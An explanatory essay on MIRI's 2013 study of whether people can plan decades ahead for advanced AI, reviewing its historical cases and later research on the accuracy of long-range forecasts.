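# MIRI's 2013 essay "Can we know what to do about AI?" and the later evidence on its question

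## What the essay asked, and who wrote it

*Can we know what to do about AI?* is an essay of about two pages on whether anyone can usefully prepare for advanced artificial intelligence decades before it exists. Jonah Sinick posted it on 9 July 2013, under the user name JonahS, on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and the future of AI. He used it to announce a research project and ask readers for ideas. The project's findings appeared later, in separate posts over the summer.

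Sinick was working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and concerned with the risks of smarter-than-human AI. He has a PhD in pure mathematics and had spent a year at the charity evaluator GiveWell, as he wrote in *Cognito Mentoring*, a later notice for a student advising service. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, commissioned the project. MIRI's board had asked him to take the post in 2011, and he left it for GiveWell in 2015, according to *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2015).

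Sinick wrote the essay, looked into the historical cases and answered the comments. Muehlhauser framed the question and wrote the central claim. Readers can easily confuse their roles, because the essay's best-known lines come from an email by Muehlhauser that Sinick quotes at length.

### Aaronson's question

Before the research began, MIRI promised to publish all of Muehlhauser and Sinick's correspondence with only minor editing, as it explained in *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013). Their email thread, *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), therefore shows where the project came from. It opens on 15 June 2013 with Muehlhauser saying he wants to answer Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT.

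That month Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, a long essay on physics and free will, had discussed people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence in perhaps 50 to 200 years. Many of them conclude that humanity's greatest problem is to make such machines friendly to human concerns. Aaronson thought they were only following conventional science to its logical end on the question of what the laws of physics allow. But he saw a practical difficulty and asked, given how little people knew about AI, "how on earth should we act on that conclusion?" He also asked how anyone could be confident that the steps they took would not raise the chance of an unfriendly AI.

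Muehlhauser's plan was to "steel-man" this objection, which means to build the strongest version of it that he and Sinick could manage, and then to reply to that version. A conversation with Aaronson complicated the plan. Aaronson explained that his doubt about how to act came from his forecast: he thought AI was probably several centuries away. Muehlhauser asked whether he would keep the objection if he shared the range of dates in Muehlhauser's own article, *When Will AI Be Created?* That article, in the summary that AI Impacts gives in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, argues for wide uncertainty, on the grounds that surveys are unreliable, that hardware trends settle little without software, and that progress in software may come in jumps. Aaronson said no. If he gave significant weight to AI within a few decades, he would almost certainly have different views about the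 most pressing tasks. (He has since gone further and conceded, in the blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that he failed to see as far ahead as those who were warning about AI.)

Aaronson conceded only that a nearer date would change his priorities. He did not say that he would then know which actions help, which was his original question.

Muehlhauser had already argued in print about when AI might arrive, but he asked Sinick to develop an objection that no argument about dates would answer: if AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the latter half of this century, how can anyone in 2013 know what to do about it, roughly 40 to 90 years ahead? Muehlhauser acknowledged that this was no longer Aaronson's own objection.

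### Claim P

The same email contains the claim central to the project, which Muehlhauser labelled P. It says that it is very hard to "nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" by highly targeted action in the present. He did not assert P, but he thought it plausible that many weak arguments and historical examples supported it, and he wanted to see them, especially the historical examples.

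A targeted intervention is an action meant to change one specific future event. Muehlhauser's example was Friendly AI research, MIRI's name for mathematical work on making a very capable AI act in humanity's interest, which he associated with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. A broad intervention is an action meant to help society handle future crises in general. His examples were better decision-making institutions and the spread of rationality.

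He wrote that targeted actions might have no lasting effect, miss their mark completely, or backfire. Friendly AI research, for example, could produce theorems that AI developers never read, theorems about a kind of machine that nobody ends up building, or results that help a careless developer reach a powerful AI sooner. Unread theorems would waste only the money and years spent on them, but helping a careless developer would leave the world worse off than if MIRI had done nothing, which was the possibility Aaronson had raised. The force of P therefore depends on what share of the failures would do harm rather than have no effect. If nearly all of them would have no effect, a small chance of a very large benefit may still justify the expense. If backfiring is as likely as success, and would do as much harm as success would do good, there is no reason to intervene even if doing so is free.

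Muehlhauser's inference from P to a change of strategy goes like this:

1. The creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, is a specific event, and in 2013 it looked like a distant one.
2. Friendly AI research is a highly targeted attempt to make that event go well.
3. If P is true, attempts of this kind seldom succeed.
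4. Friendly AI research is therefore unlikely to improve the way AGI arrives.
5. Broad interventions do not need to hit one distant event, so P does not count against them.
6. People who worry about AGI should therefore put their effort into broad interventions.

Sinick put this tentatively: P would "weigh against" targeted interventions and might weigh in favor of broad ones. His caution was warranted, because the argument has at least two gaps. First, P gives no reason to believe that broad interventions work. If someone improves a government's decision-making in 2013 in the hope of a wiser response to AGI in 2060, the improvement may also have faded by then, and its effect will be hard to trace either way. Second, many interventions are neither fully targeted nor fully broad. Sinick himself mentioned lobbying for government regulation of AI research as less targeted than MIRI's mathematics.

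The other gap concerns the purpose of research. A commenter called terrymac agreed that thinking about Friendly AI would rarely achieve its goal, but expected it to add small pieces of knowledge that might combine with other people's work ten or twenty years later. If so, Friendly AI research could be worth doing even though P is true.

### Foreseeing, choosing and succeeding

To "know what to do" about a distant event, a person must foresee it, identify an action that would help, and take that action successfully. Sinick's essay does not separate these requirements. P is about choosing an action and having it succeed, so a record of accurate predictions would not refute it.

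The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius shows that someone can foresee an event and still be wrong about which action would help. In 1896 he worked out how the Earth's temperature depends on the carbon dioxide in the air, and he recognized that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. He also thought the warming would be good for people. Sinick wrote to Muehlhauser on 22 June that if others had believed Arrhenius and burned more fuel for humanity's benefit, they would, on present understanding, have done more harm than good. Arrhenius was largely ignored, so the question of whether the action would have had its intended effect never arose.

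### The eleven candidates

Sinick's method was to study people who had predicted something ten or more years ahead and used the prediction to guide their actions. He and Muehlhauser drew up a list of candidates, and *Can we know what to do about AI?* gives eleven.

The list begins with Arrhenius. It continues with the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried around 1935 to keep his patent on the atomic bomb secret from Germany, and with efforts between 1950 and 1980 to win the Cold War decades later, for instance by educating gifted children. The mathematician Norbert Wiener is included for his 1960 warnings about AI. Three entries date from the 1970s debates over growth and dangerous technology: *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book on unchecked population and economic growth; the WASH-1400 study of nuclear reactor safety; and the Asilomar conference, which set safety guidelines for recombinant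 DNA. The next two are China's one-child policy and a think tank that the Ford Foundation set up in India in 1980, which may have helped the country out of its 1991 financial crisis. The last two, long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies and long-term computer security research, have question marks for dates and are closer to headings than to cases.

The two men chose Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* and Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* as background reading, both about why predictions fail. By the end of the thread in mid-August, Sinick had read Silver's book but not Tetlock's.

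Sinick's replies to readers' suggestions narrowed the search further. Nick Beckstead's long list included legislation with delayed effects and, as mundane examples, mortgages and retirement savings. Sinick answered that people making such plans have clear precedents. He thought California's building codes were a poor match for the same reason, because the state has fairly frequent large earthquakes, whereas AI risk involves an event that has never happened before. When James Miller suggested Constantine's choice of an easily defended site for his new capital, Sinick doubted that anything so old could tell him much about AI. Miller replied that age should not matter if the question is whether our species can carry out long-term plans at all.

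Sinick's filter makes sense for AGI, which has no precedent. It also removes most of the areas in which people routinely plan decades ahead and usually succeed, so a poor record in the remaining cases would be weak evidence about human planning in general.

### Famous cases and success rates

The comment readers rated highest came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks. He observed that many of the cases are known *because* they proved prescient or had a large impact, so the ratio of successes to failures among them is "almost meaningless". Sinick thought that was too strong and asked what selection effect Shulman had in mind. He added that he and Muehlhauser were looking for systematic differences between successes and failures, not simply counting them, which Shulman had agreed could be interesting.

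The distortion could be large. Suppose people have made 100 serious long-range plans and 10 of them worked. If historians remember 8 of the successes and only 4 of the 90 failures, the success rate among remembered plans will be two in three, when the true rate is one in ten. The bias can also make the success rate look too low, since a spectacular failure may be as memorable as a success.

The emails suggest that both biases were present. Szilard, Arrhenius and the reactor study came to the list from a draft paper, where Muehlhauser and a co-author had used them as examples of people reasoning usefully about the future. They had cut the passage because they had no time to check the examples. *The Limits to Growth* suggests the opposite bias, because Muehlhauser knew it as a supposedly failed prophecy whose failures some academics considered exaggerated.

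Shulman's objection weakens the project more than Sinick acknowledges in his reply. "Very hard" is a claim about how often something succeeds, so a list that cannot yield a success rate can neither confirm nor refute P. One clear success would show that targeted action can work across decades, but not how likely it is to work. The objection affects the comparison of successes with failures somewhat less, but that comparison can also mislead if the traits being studied, such as boldness, also help make a forecaster famous.

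A reader of MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* later suggested that the researchers define a domain in advance and study every long-term prediction in it, for instance the first 100 studies that a fixed database search returns. This would keep fame from affecting which predictions they studied, but it would not solve another problem raised in the same discussion. When people heed a warning and avoid the danger, the prediction looks wrong afterwards, and these may be the cases that matter most to an organization hoping to avert a disaster.

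### Could history ever be enough?

The user Shminux, now Shmi on the forum, doubted that any set of historical cases would be persuasive, however carefully chosen. Shminux said the "fog of the future" was the main obstacle to taking MIRI more seriously. Shminux might reconsider if given a convincing, high-confidence argument that research could cut the odds of human extinction from 10% to 1%, but thought that no historical example could provide one and that reasoning about how history might have gone differently was too uncertain to count.

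Shulman replied that the bar was far too high. By his rough figures, the world had spent about $100 million on tracking asteroids and had removed, at a generous estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The nine percentage points in Shminux's example are 90,000 times as much, and would be worth $9 trillion at the same price per unit of risk. Governments and large foundations would step in long before the evidence looked that good.

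This answers the demand for a huge effect but not the demand for confidence, because the asteroid calculation works only if one knows that tracking asteroids reduces the danger. Shminux replied to Sinick that the problem was too little confidence that acting, or not acting, would change the risk from AGI in a known way, and that this was also true of less targeted measures such as regulation. Shminux's position therefore differs from the argument from P, which at least supports broad interventions, because doubt of this kind gives no guidance on what to do.

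Sinick offered the policies that protect the ozone layer as a counterexample. Shminux answered that experiments had already confirmed the link between the chemicals and the damage, so nobody needed to argue from history. Nobody in 2013 could run a comparable experiment on AGI. Sinick said that Shminux's position was close to his own, but that he would revise his view if he learned of a non-negligible chance of AGI within 20 years.

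## What the historical cases showed

On 4 September 2013, Muehlhauser published Sinick's findings on MIRI's blog. MIRI had examined only a few cases, said it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and wanted feedback before continuing.

Most of the findings concern *The Limits to Growth*, Arrhenius and Wiener. Sinick set aside nearly all the other candidates, either because he thought they had little bearing on AI or because he could not establish what had happened. His emails and case notes show how he reached each conclusion, sometimes on very little evidence.

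### A verdict that reading the book reversed

Before reading *The Limits to Growth*, Sinick wrote to Muehlhauser on 22 June that the project had been "a priori doomed to failure". None of the four authors was over 31, two had not finished their doctorates, and only Donella Meadows had a strong research record. They also seemed to have missed the obvious point that when a resource grows scarce, its price rises and people find substitutes. Sinick drew a lesson for MIRI, whose staff were similarly young and inexperienced, and said he was comfortable calling the investigation complete.

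Muehlhauser asked whether the book's analysis had missed the mark, because otherwise they could only guess how well age and prestige predict accuracy. By 7 July Sinick had read most of the book and changed his mind. He now found it careful and thought that both its critics and its admirers had misrepresented it. The book discusses substitution at length in its fourth chapter. It argues that growing resource use brings growing pollution even if resources never run out, that pollution becomes vastly more expensive to cut as it approaches zero, and that enough pollution could cause a collapse by itself.

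MIRI's summary adds that the book makes no significant predictions that turned out to be wrong. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the book makes hardly any unconditional predictions. According to Sinick's *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* (2013), its core claim is that society will probably collapse by 2100 if resource use keeps growing exponentially. That claim can't be judged until the end of the century if growth continues, and it goes untested if growth stops.

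In 2008, Graham Turner compared the book's scenarios with what had happened so far and argued that the world was following one that ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data in 2021 and found that two scenarios fitted best, only one of which ends in collapse. Since scenarios with different endings can fit the same decades about equally well, a good fit to date is poor evidence about the ending. Sinick's friend Vipul Naik had similarly warned him in June that modellers design their models to do well in the near term, so early success is weak support for bolder claims about later decades.

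The case also tests P poorly. Muehlhauser wanted to know whether anyone carried out the book's policy recommendations and what effect they had, but the book makes none. Sinick meant to look for policies that other people had based on it, but the published findings don't name any.

### Arrhenius: sound physics, wrong guesses

Arrhenius found that when carbon dioxide increases by a constant factor, temperature rises by a constant amount. In modern notation the warming is

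ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀),

where C₀ and C are the old and new concentrations and S is the warming from one doubling. If S is 3°C, doubling the gas warms the planet by 3°C and quadrupling it warms the planet by 6°C. Sinick noted that scientists still use this equation. But two people can agree on the equation and disagree widely about S.

In a paragraph they cut from their draft, Muehlhauser and his co-author said that Arrhenius had predicted the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide "within 2°C". His 1896 table, as Ponce reports in *The science of global warming*, gives figures from 4.95°C near the equator to 6.05°C in the far north. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Arrhenius's figures are 1.95 to 3.05°C above the best estimate, so only the very lowest is within 2°C of it. They are 0.95 to 2.05°C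 above the top of the likely range. His calculation, done by hand, is still impressive, but the draft overstated its accuracy. MIRI's September summary praises the modelling without repeating the "within 2°C" claim.

His other two guesses mattered more for policy. He did not foresee how widely people would use fossil fuels, and he thought significant warming would take about 3,000 years, according to History of Information. He also expected the warming to be beneficial.

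Acting on the prediction at the time would also have meant choosing between experts. The physicist Knut Ångström had a rival model in which extra carbon dioxide caused no warming, and other scientists later thought the oceans would absorb the gas. Sinick favored Arrhenius's view because Arrhenius seemed the more accomplished scientist, and did not investigate further.

According to a history by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Arrhenius did the calculation to explain the ice ages. He was not trying to plan for the future either, so his mistakes are weak evidence about how well deliberate planners do.

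### Wiener and the unemployed

Wiener believed that unless society took countermeasures, automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a depression far worse than that of the 1930s. He acted on this forecast after the war by approaching union leaders. Most were unresponsive. Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers showed more interest in 1949, but no coordinated plan resulted.

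In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013), Sinick called the forecast naive, at least in hindsight. By his reading of the American figures, unemployment was around 6% when Wiener wrote and around 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Depression. The standard economic explanation is that when machines reduce the labor needed for one product, workers move to making others. Sinick thought Wiener had relied on a single argument that felt strong and had not tried hard enough to learn why other people were unconcerned.

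Several readers thought this unfair. Wiener was writing about a *second* industrial revolution, in which machines would replace routine thought as well as muscle. He wrote that once it was complete, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". That revolution had not happened by 2013, so the unemployment figures could not show he was wrong. One reader added that if machines could do every job an average person can do, for less than the person needs to live on, there would be no other work to move to. Sinick replied that Wiener's approach to the unions suggested he expected trouble soon. The reader had found no date for it in Wiener's writings, and Sinick came to agree that the later writings seemed to be about AGI.

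Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, questioned another part of the verdict when MIRI posted the findings there. MIRI had repeated Sinick's remark that Wiener did not seem to have revised his views much as evidence came in. Wei Dai asked what evidence Sinick meant, and pointed out that Wiener no longer mentioned unemployment when he wrote about the social effects of automation again 13 years later. Sinick answered that he no longer remembered his reasons and might not have had good ones. He guessed that he had relied on a general belief that people rarely seek out other views. Wei Dai objected that a project meant to gather evidence should not report its author's prior beliefs as findings.

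Sinick kept his main conclusion that Wiener's apparent failure is no evidence that AI is unpredictable, because either Wiener used a poor method and a better one might have worked, or he was not wrong. As of late 2026, US unemployment is far below its 1930s level, but AI can now do much of the routine mental work that Wiener had in mind, so his forecast is harder to dismiss than it was in 2013.

### One accident in 20,000 years

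The cut paragraph also credited WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor safety study led by the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, with predicting details of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The study estimated one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. In *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* (2013), Sinick observed that the accident came after only about 500 such years.

At the study's rate, the expected number of accidents in 500 reactor-years is 500 / 20,000 = 0.025, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5%. If the true rate had been one per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance would have been about 39%, or about 16 times as high. The accident is therefore fairly strong evidence that the estimate was too low, though it could have been bad luck. This evidence is weaker because the study did not cover reactors of the Three Mile Island type. Readers also suggested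 that 500 reactor-years was only the American total. Worldwide experience was perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 reactor-years, which raises the chance at the study's rate to between 5% and 7%.

Sinick concluded that the study had little relevance to AI because many people were already worried about reactors, the problem was highly technical, and the study made so many small predictions that admirers could pick out the successful ones afterwards. He called it obsolete apart from its pioneering use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a disaster from the chances of the smaller failures that could combine to cause it.

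*The Reactor Safety Study*, by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) historian Tom Wellock, gives that exception much more weight. Officials had wanted the study it describes, WASH-1400, to prove that reactors were safe, and the study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. A review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disowned the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. WASH-1400 had found that small coolant leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The commissions that investigated it called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered the method important to licensing and reactor design.

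Wellock's account supports the cut paragraph more than Sinick's does. It also gives a precedent for terrymac's argument that research that misses its immediate goal can still produce something others use later. In this case, though, the later use came within a few years, and it took an accident to change the regulators' minds.

### Stories that Sinick could not check

China's one-child policy was a targeted intervention on an enormous scale, and Sinick could not tell whether it had done good or harm. Fertility fell from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, and then to 1.63. More than three quarters of the fall came before the policy had much time to work, and some of the rest would probably have happened anyway. The policy also led to human rights violations and a shortage of women. Sinick guessed it was bad on balance, but said his reasons were superficial and more research would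 probably not settle the matter.

The economist Lant Pritchett told GiveWell that the Ford Foundation's think tank in India seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, but then influenced most of the people who steered the country out of its 1991 crisis. He said the recovery was worth trillions of dollars. If the story is true, the think tank would be a spectacular success. When Sinick asked for sources, Pritchett knew of no papers and said he had heard the story from people involved. A researcher he suggested did not reply.

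The Indian case would be an example of a *broad* intervention working. The foundation exposed Indians to ideas about economic policy, and Pritchett did not suggest that it foresaw a crisis in 1991. The argument from P depends on such examples, and this was the most promising one the project found.

### Szilard and Asilomar at greater length

MIRI later studied two of the cases far more carefully. Its researcher Katja Grace wrote reports of roughly seventy pages each on Szilard and the 1975 Asilomar conference.

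Sinick had dismissed Szilard's case because the foresight it required seemed too easy. He wrote that a chain reaction was obviously dangerous and that a Jewish refugee from the Nazis would obviously want to hide it from them. The historian Alex Wellerstein gave Grace a very different account in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. When Szilard filed his patent in 1934, nobody knew of a nuclear process that could sustain a chain reaction, and scientists did not discover fission until late 1938. Szilard was in effect claiming that if such a process existed, it could release a great deal of energy. He planned to look for it among the wrong elements, and British officials had some reason to regard him as a crank.

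Wellerstein also doubted that Szilard meant the patent to stop the Germans. He thought Szilard wanted the British authorities to notice the idea and pay for research. Grace's report leaves Szilard's motive open, but MIRI's summary of it, *New report* (2015), says that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military.

Szilard had more success in 1939, when he persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive results. The effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published his measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. His publication prompted several governments to start weapons programs. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though this may not have mattered, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Even this modest success qualifies MIRI's 2013 remark that concealing a discovery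 rarely delays progress for long. The letter that Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt led to a government committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American program, which Wellerstein traces to a British report of 1941.

Grace's work makes Szilard's case more relevant to P than Sinick believed, but less encouraging than the cut paragraph implied. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) calls Szilard's patent a "reasonably good example" of early action on an unfamiliar danger, based on its resemblance to AI safety work rather than its success. Wellerstein thinks the patent helped mainly by keeping Szilard thinking about chain reactions, so that he understood the importance of fission at once. Szilard did his most effective work after that, about six years before the bomb, when he knew much better what he was dealing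 with.

Sinick had read only the Wikipedia article on Asilomar and its references, and offered no verdict. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, asked whether the meeting shared the features that make AI safety work look unpromising. It shared several, since the danger was fairly new and hard to reason about, scientists could not safely learn from mistakes, and most of the precautions were useful only if the danger was real. But many eminent biologists were already concerned, and the experiments were ready to begin. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Grace found no sign of action aimed at a risk 15 years away.

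The outcome was also mixed. Scientists universally observed a voluntary pause in the research, and the safety guidelines were widely followed, even by companies that had no obligation to do so. The dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent. Experts disagree about whether the participants should have known that, and Grace could not tell how much the precautions would have helped if the dangers had been real. The clearest benefit of this targeted effort was a broad one, better safety practice in laboratories generally. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves when a risk is near, but P is about distant events.

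### Would policy-makers do any better?

On 12 September 2013, eight days after the planning study, MIRI published a companion study by Sinick on how governments might handle AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six features that would make a past event a good analogy. Its two fullest comparisons look like this:

| Expected feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
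|---|---|---|
| The threat arrives at an unpredictable time | Yes, though crises recur | No, the disease was ancient |
| The world has little experience of it | Partly; it was new in scale, not in kind | Partly; some countries had already eliminated the disease |
| A good outcome needs global coordination | National coordination, but among many actors | Yes, though of a different kind |
| Preparation takes careful work in advance | Sinick could not tell | Most of the work preceded the campaign |
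| Policy-makers have personal reasons to solve it | Some did, but others earned large bonuses | Yes; success would end the cost of vaccination |
| The stakes are global | Closest in scale of the cases he studied | Yes; about 2 million deaths a year by 1966 |

Sinick thought the financial crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with AI. The crisis hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to foresee and prevent it. Senior officials were overconfident and dismissed warnings about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some risks. He feared that people who thought the danger from AI was small would likewise leave it to somebody else. His account of the crisis came almost entirely from one book by the economist Alan Blinder.

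He gave less weight to climate change because its worst effects fall on poor countries, not on the people making policy. The ozone layer was a possible counterexample, in which governments solved a global problem surprisingly quickly, but Sinick had summarized only the first hundred pages of a book about it.

The companion study is relevant to the choice between targeted and broad interventions. If governments handle novel dangers badly, better institutions could do a great deal of good. But neither study included a verified case of people knowing how to build them decades in advance.

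### How much reading lay behind the findings

Sinick spent about two months on the planning study and was still adding candidate cases partway through. He never investigated asteroid defense, computer security or long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies, and he relied on other people's summaries for most of the other cases. He told Wei Dai that justifying every statement in the emails would have taken too long. Leaving statements unjustified is reasonable in private notes, but MIRI's published summary repeated some of the emails' least supported judgments.

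*The Limits to Growth* shows roughly how reliable such judgments are. Sinick examined this case most closely, and reading the book overturned his first opinion. Szilard's story changed almost as much when Grace studied it properly. No one re-examined most of the other cases, and doing so would not have removed the selection effect that Shulman had pointed out.

Sinick explained Wiener's error by calling him a "hedgehog", a thinker who relies on one big idea, rather than a "fox", who draws on many. This is the best-known distinction in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, which Sinick had not read. He knew of Tetlock's research from Nate Silver's book.

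## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Sinick studied a handful of cases, and their fame influenced the selection. Other researchers have tried to avoid both problems by collecting many long-range forecasts (those looking at least ten years ahead) and grading them all by the same rules.

### What it takes to grade a forecast

To grade a forecast, people need the forecaster to describe the event precisely enough that they can later agree on whether it happened, and to say how probable it is. *The Limits to Growth* is hard to grade because it gives conditional scenarios instead. Someone must also be able to find out what happened, and the grader needs a baseline, which is the score that an effortless method would have earned on the same questions.

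The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% therefore expects to score 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

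The baseline matters because many questions are easy. If only 12% of the events on a list happen, a person who answers 12% every time will average about 0.11. That is much better than 0.25, but it takes no knowledge of any particular case.

### Muehlhauser tries again

Muehlhauser returned to the subject at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he asked how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be and how much anyone should rely on them. He complained that most existing arguments were anecdotal, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing failures. Shulman had found much the same problem with the 2013 project.

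The ideal test would be experiments on different forecasting methods, but each would take at least ten years, so Muehlhauser looked for large collections of old forecasts that others had already graded. He found only a few. Albright (2002) graded forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kott and Perconti (2018) graded 20- to 30-year forecasts of military technology. Fye and colleagues (2013) graded a large collection and were unusually open about their methods.

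He also paid Fye's group for a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone, with a target of at least 400. He favored documents whose authors had made a serious effort and had considered which plans made sense given their forecasts. This was close to the 2013 question on a much larger scale, but the follow-up graded only the forecasts, not the plans.

The result disappointed Muehlhauser. The graders had treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. For example, a 1975 document correctly described the antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985, but the graders marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the study.

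He gave seven reasons why past forecasting exercises had taught him so little:

1. Many forecasts are too vague. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether a chess computer would count.
2. Some are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the United States about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The graders found two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people only from age 15.
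3. Forecasters rarely state probabilities, and words are a poor substitute. In 1961 the US military chiefs told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.
4. There is usually no baseline, so a grader cannot tell skill from easy questions.
5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check them.
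6. Very few studies could show *why* some forecasts were better than others, which would ideally take a randomized trial.
7. Even good results might not apply to Open Philanthropy, whose staff forecast different things and have different training.

The Kahn and Wiener book shows how much the missing probabilities matter. Holden Karnofsky, who was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that about 45% of its forecasts came true. Muehlhauser read the two men as 90% to 95% confident and called them grossly overconfident. Someone who says 90% every time and is right 45% of the time averages 0.45 on the Brier score, far worse than someone who always says 50%. If Kahn and Wiener had said 45% every time, the same forecasts would have averaged about 0.25. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but thinks whether they had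 any insight is a separate question.

Muehlhauser concluded that the record of long-range forecasts is mostly impossible to grade, not that the forecasts were bad. He also concluded that Open Philanthropy should keep making numerical forecasts in the hope of eventually learning from them. A record that cannot be graded is not evidence for or against P, whereas finding that forecasts decades ahead were no better than guesses would have strongly supported P, because people can hardly aim at an event they cannot foresee. Six years after commissioning a study of about a dozen cases, Muehlhauser had found that even hundreds of forecasts would not settle the question unless they were written in a form that anyone could check.

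Philip Tetlock has written, in a widely repeated claim, that expert accuracy in the research behind *Expert Political Judgment* "declined toward chance five years out". When Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found a smaller decline than he had assumed. The experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and about 16 points for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from roughly 16% to 13%. The experts were not very accurate at either range, but their ability to predict did not disappear at five years.

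### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but were not famous for having been right. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Because they were famous for their stories, choosing them reduces the selection effect that was a problem in the 2013 project. Arb took the predictions only from their nonfiction.

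In about eight weeks, its researchers gathered 475 files, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction, and pulled out every prediction they could find. They graded each as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss, and estimated how far it had departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

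| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring unclear cases | Share right, counting unclear cases as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Among the predictions Arb rated most difficult, Asimov was right in 10 of 21 clear cases, Clarke in 14 of 24 and Heinlein in 1 of 17. Leech (2022) judged in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

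Karnofsky was more impressed, at least by Asimov. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. He also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought that being right about half the time was good for casual guesses this detailed. He admitted that he had no numerical benchmark and was relying on his own sense of how hard the predictions were.

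The programmer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite verdict that September. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, summarizes his review as arguing that futurists' record is "overall quite bad" and that this counts against today's long-range predictions too. Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Of his own predictions that Luu could score, Michio Kaku got 3% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%.

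Luu also objected to how Arb and Karnofsky had scored predictions. Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages, whereas Luu would count them as misses. Arb had marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, which could hardly have turned out wrong. Luu thought the futurists failed because they knew their subjects superficially and applied one big idea to everything, much as Sinick had said of Norbert Wiener. People with deep technical knowledge did better in Luu's review, but he had picked them from memory and warned that this could bias the comparison.

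Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on who grades him. He has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Luu graded a list that one of Kurzweil's associates had cited to support that figure, and found 4 of the 59 predictions correct. Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among his predictions about 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

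Luu's strictness is a useful corrective, but his sample consists of people who became famous for bold visions. Arb's sample is a fairer test of what thoughtful people can do. Neither sample has stated probabilities or a baseline, so there is no way to settle whether a 40% success rate is good.

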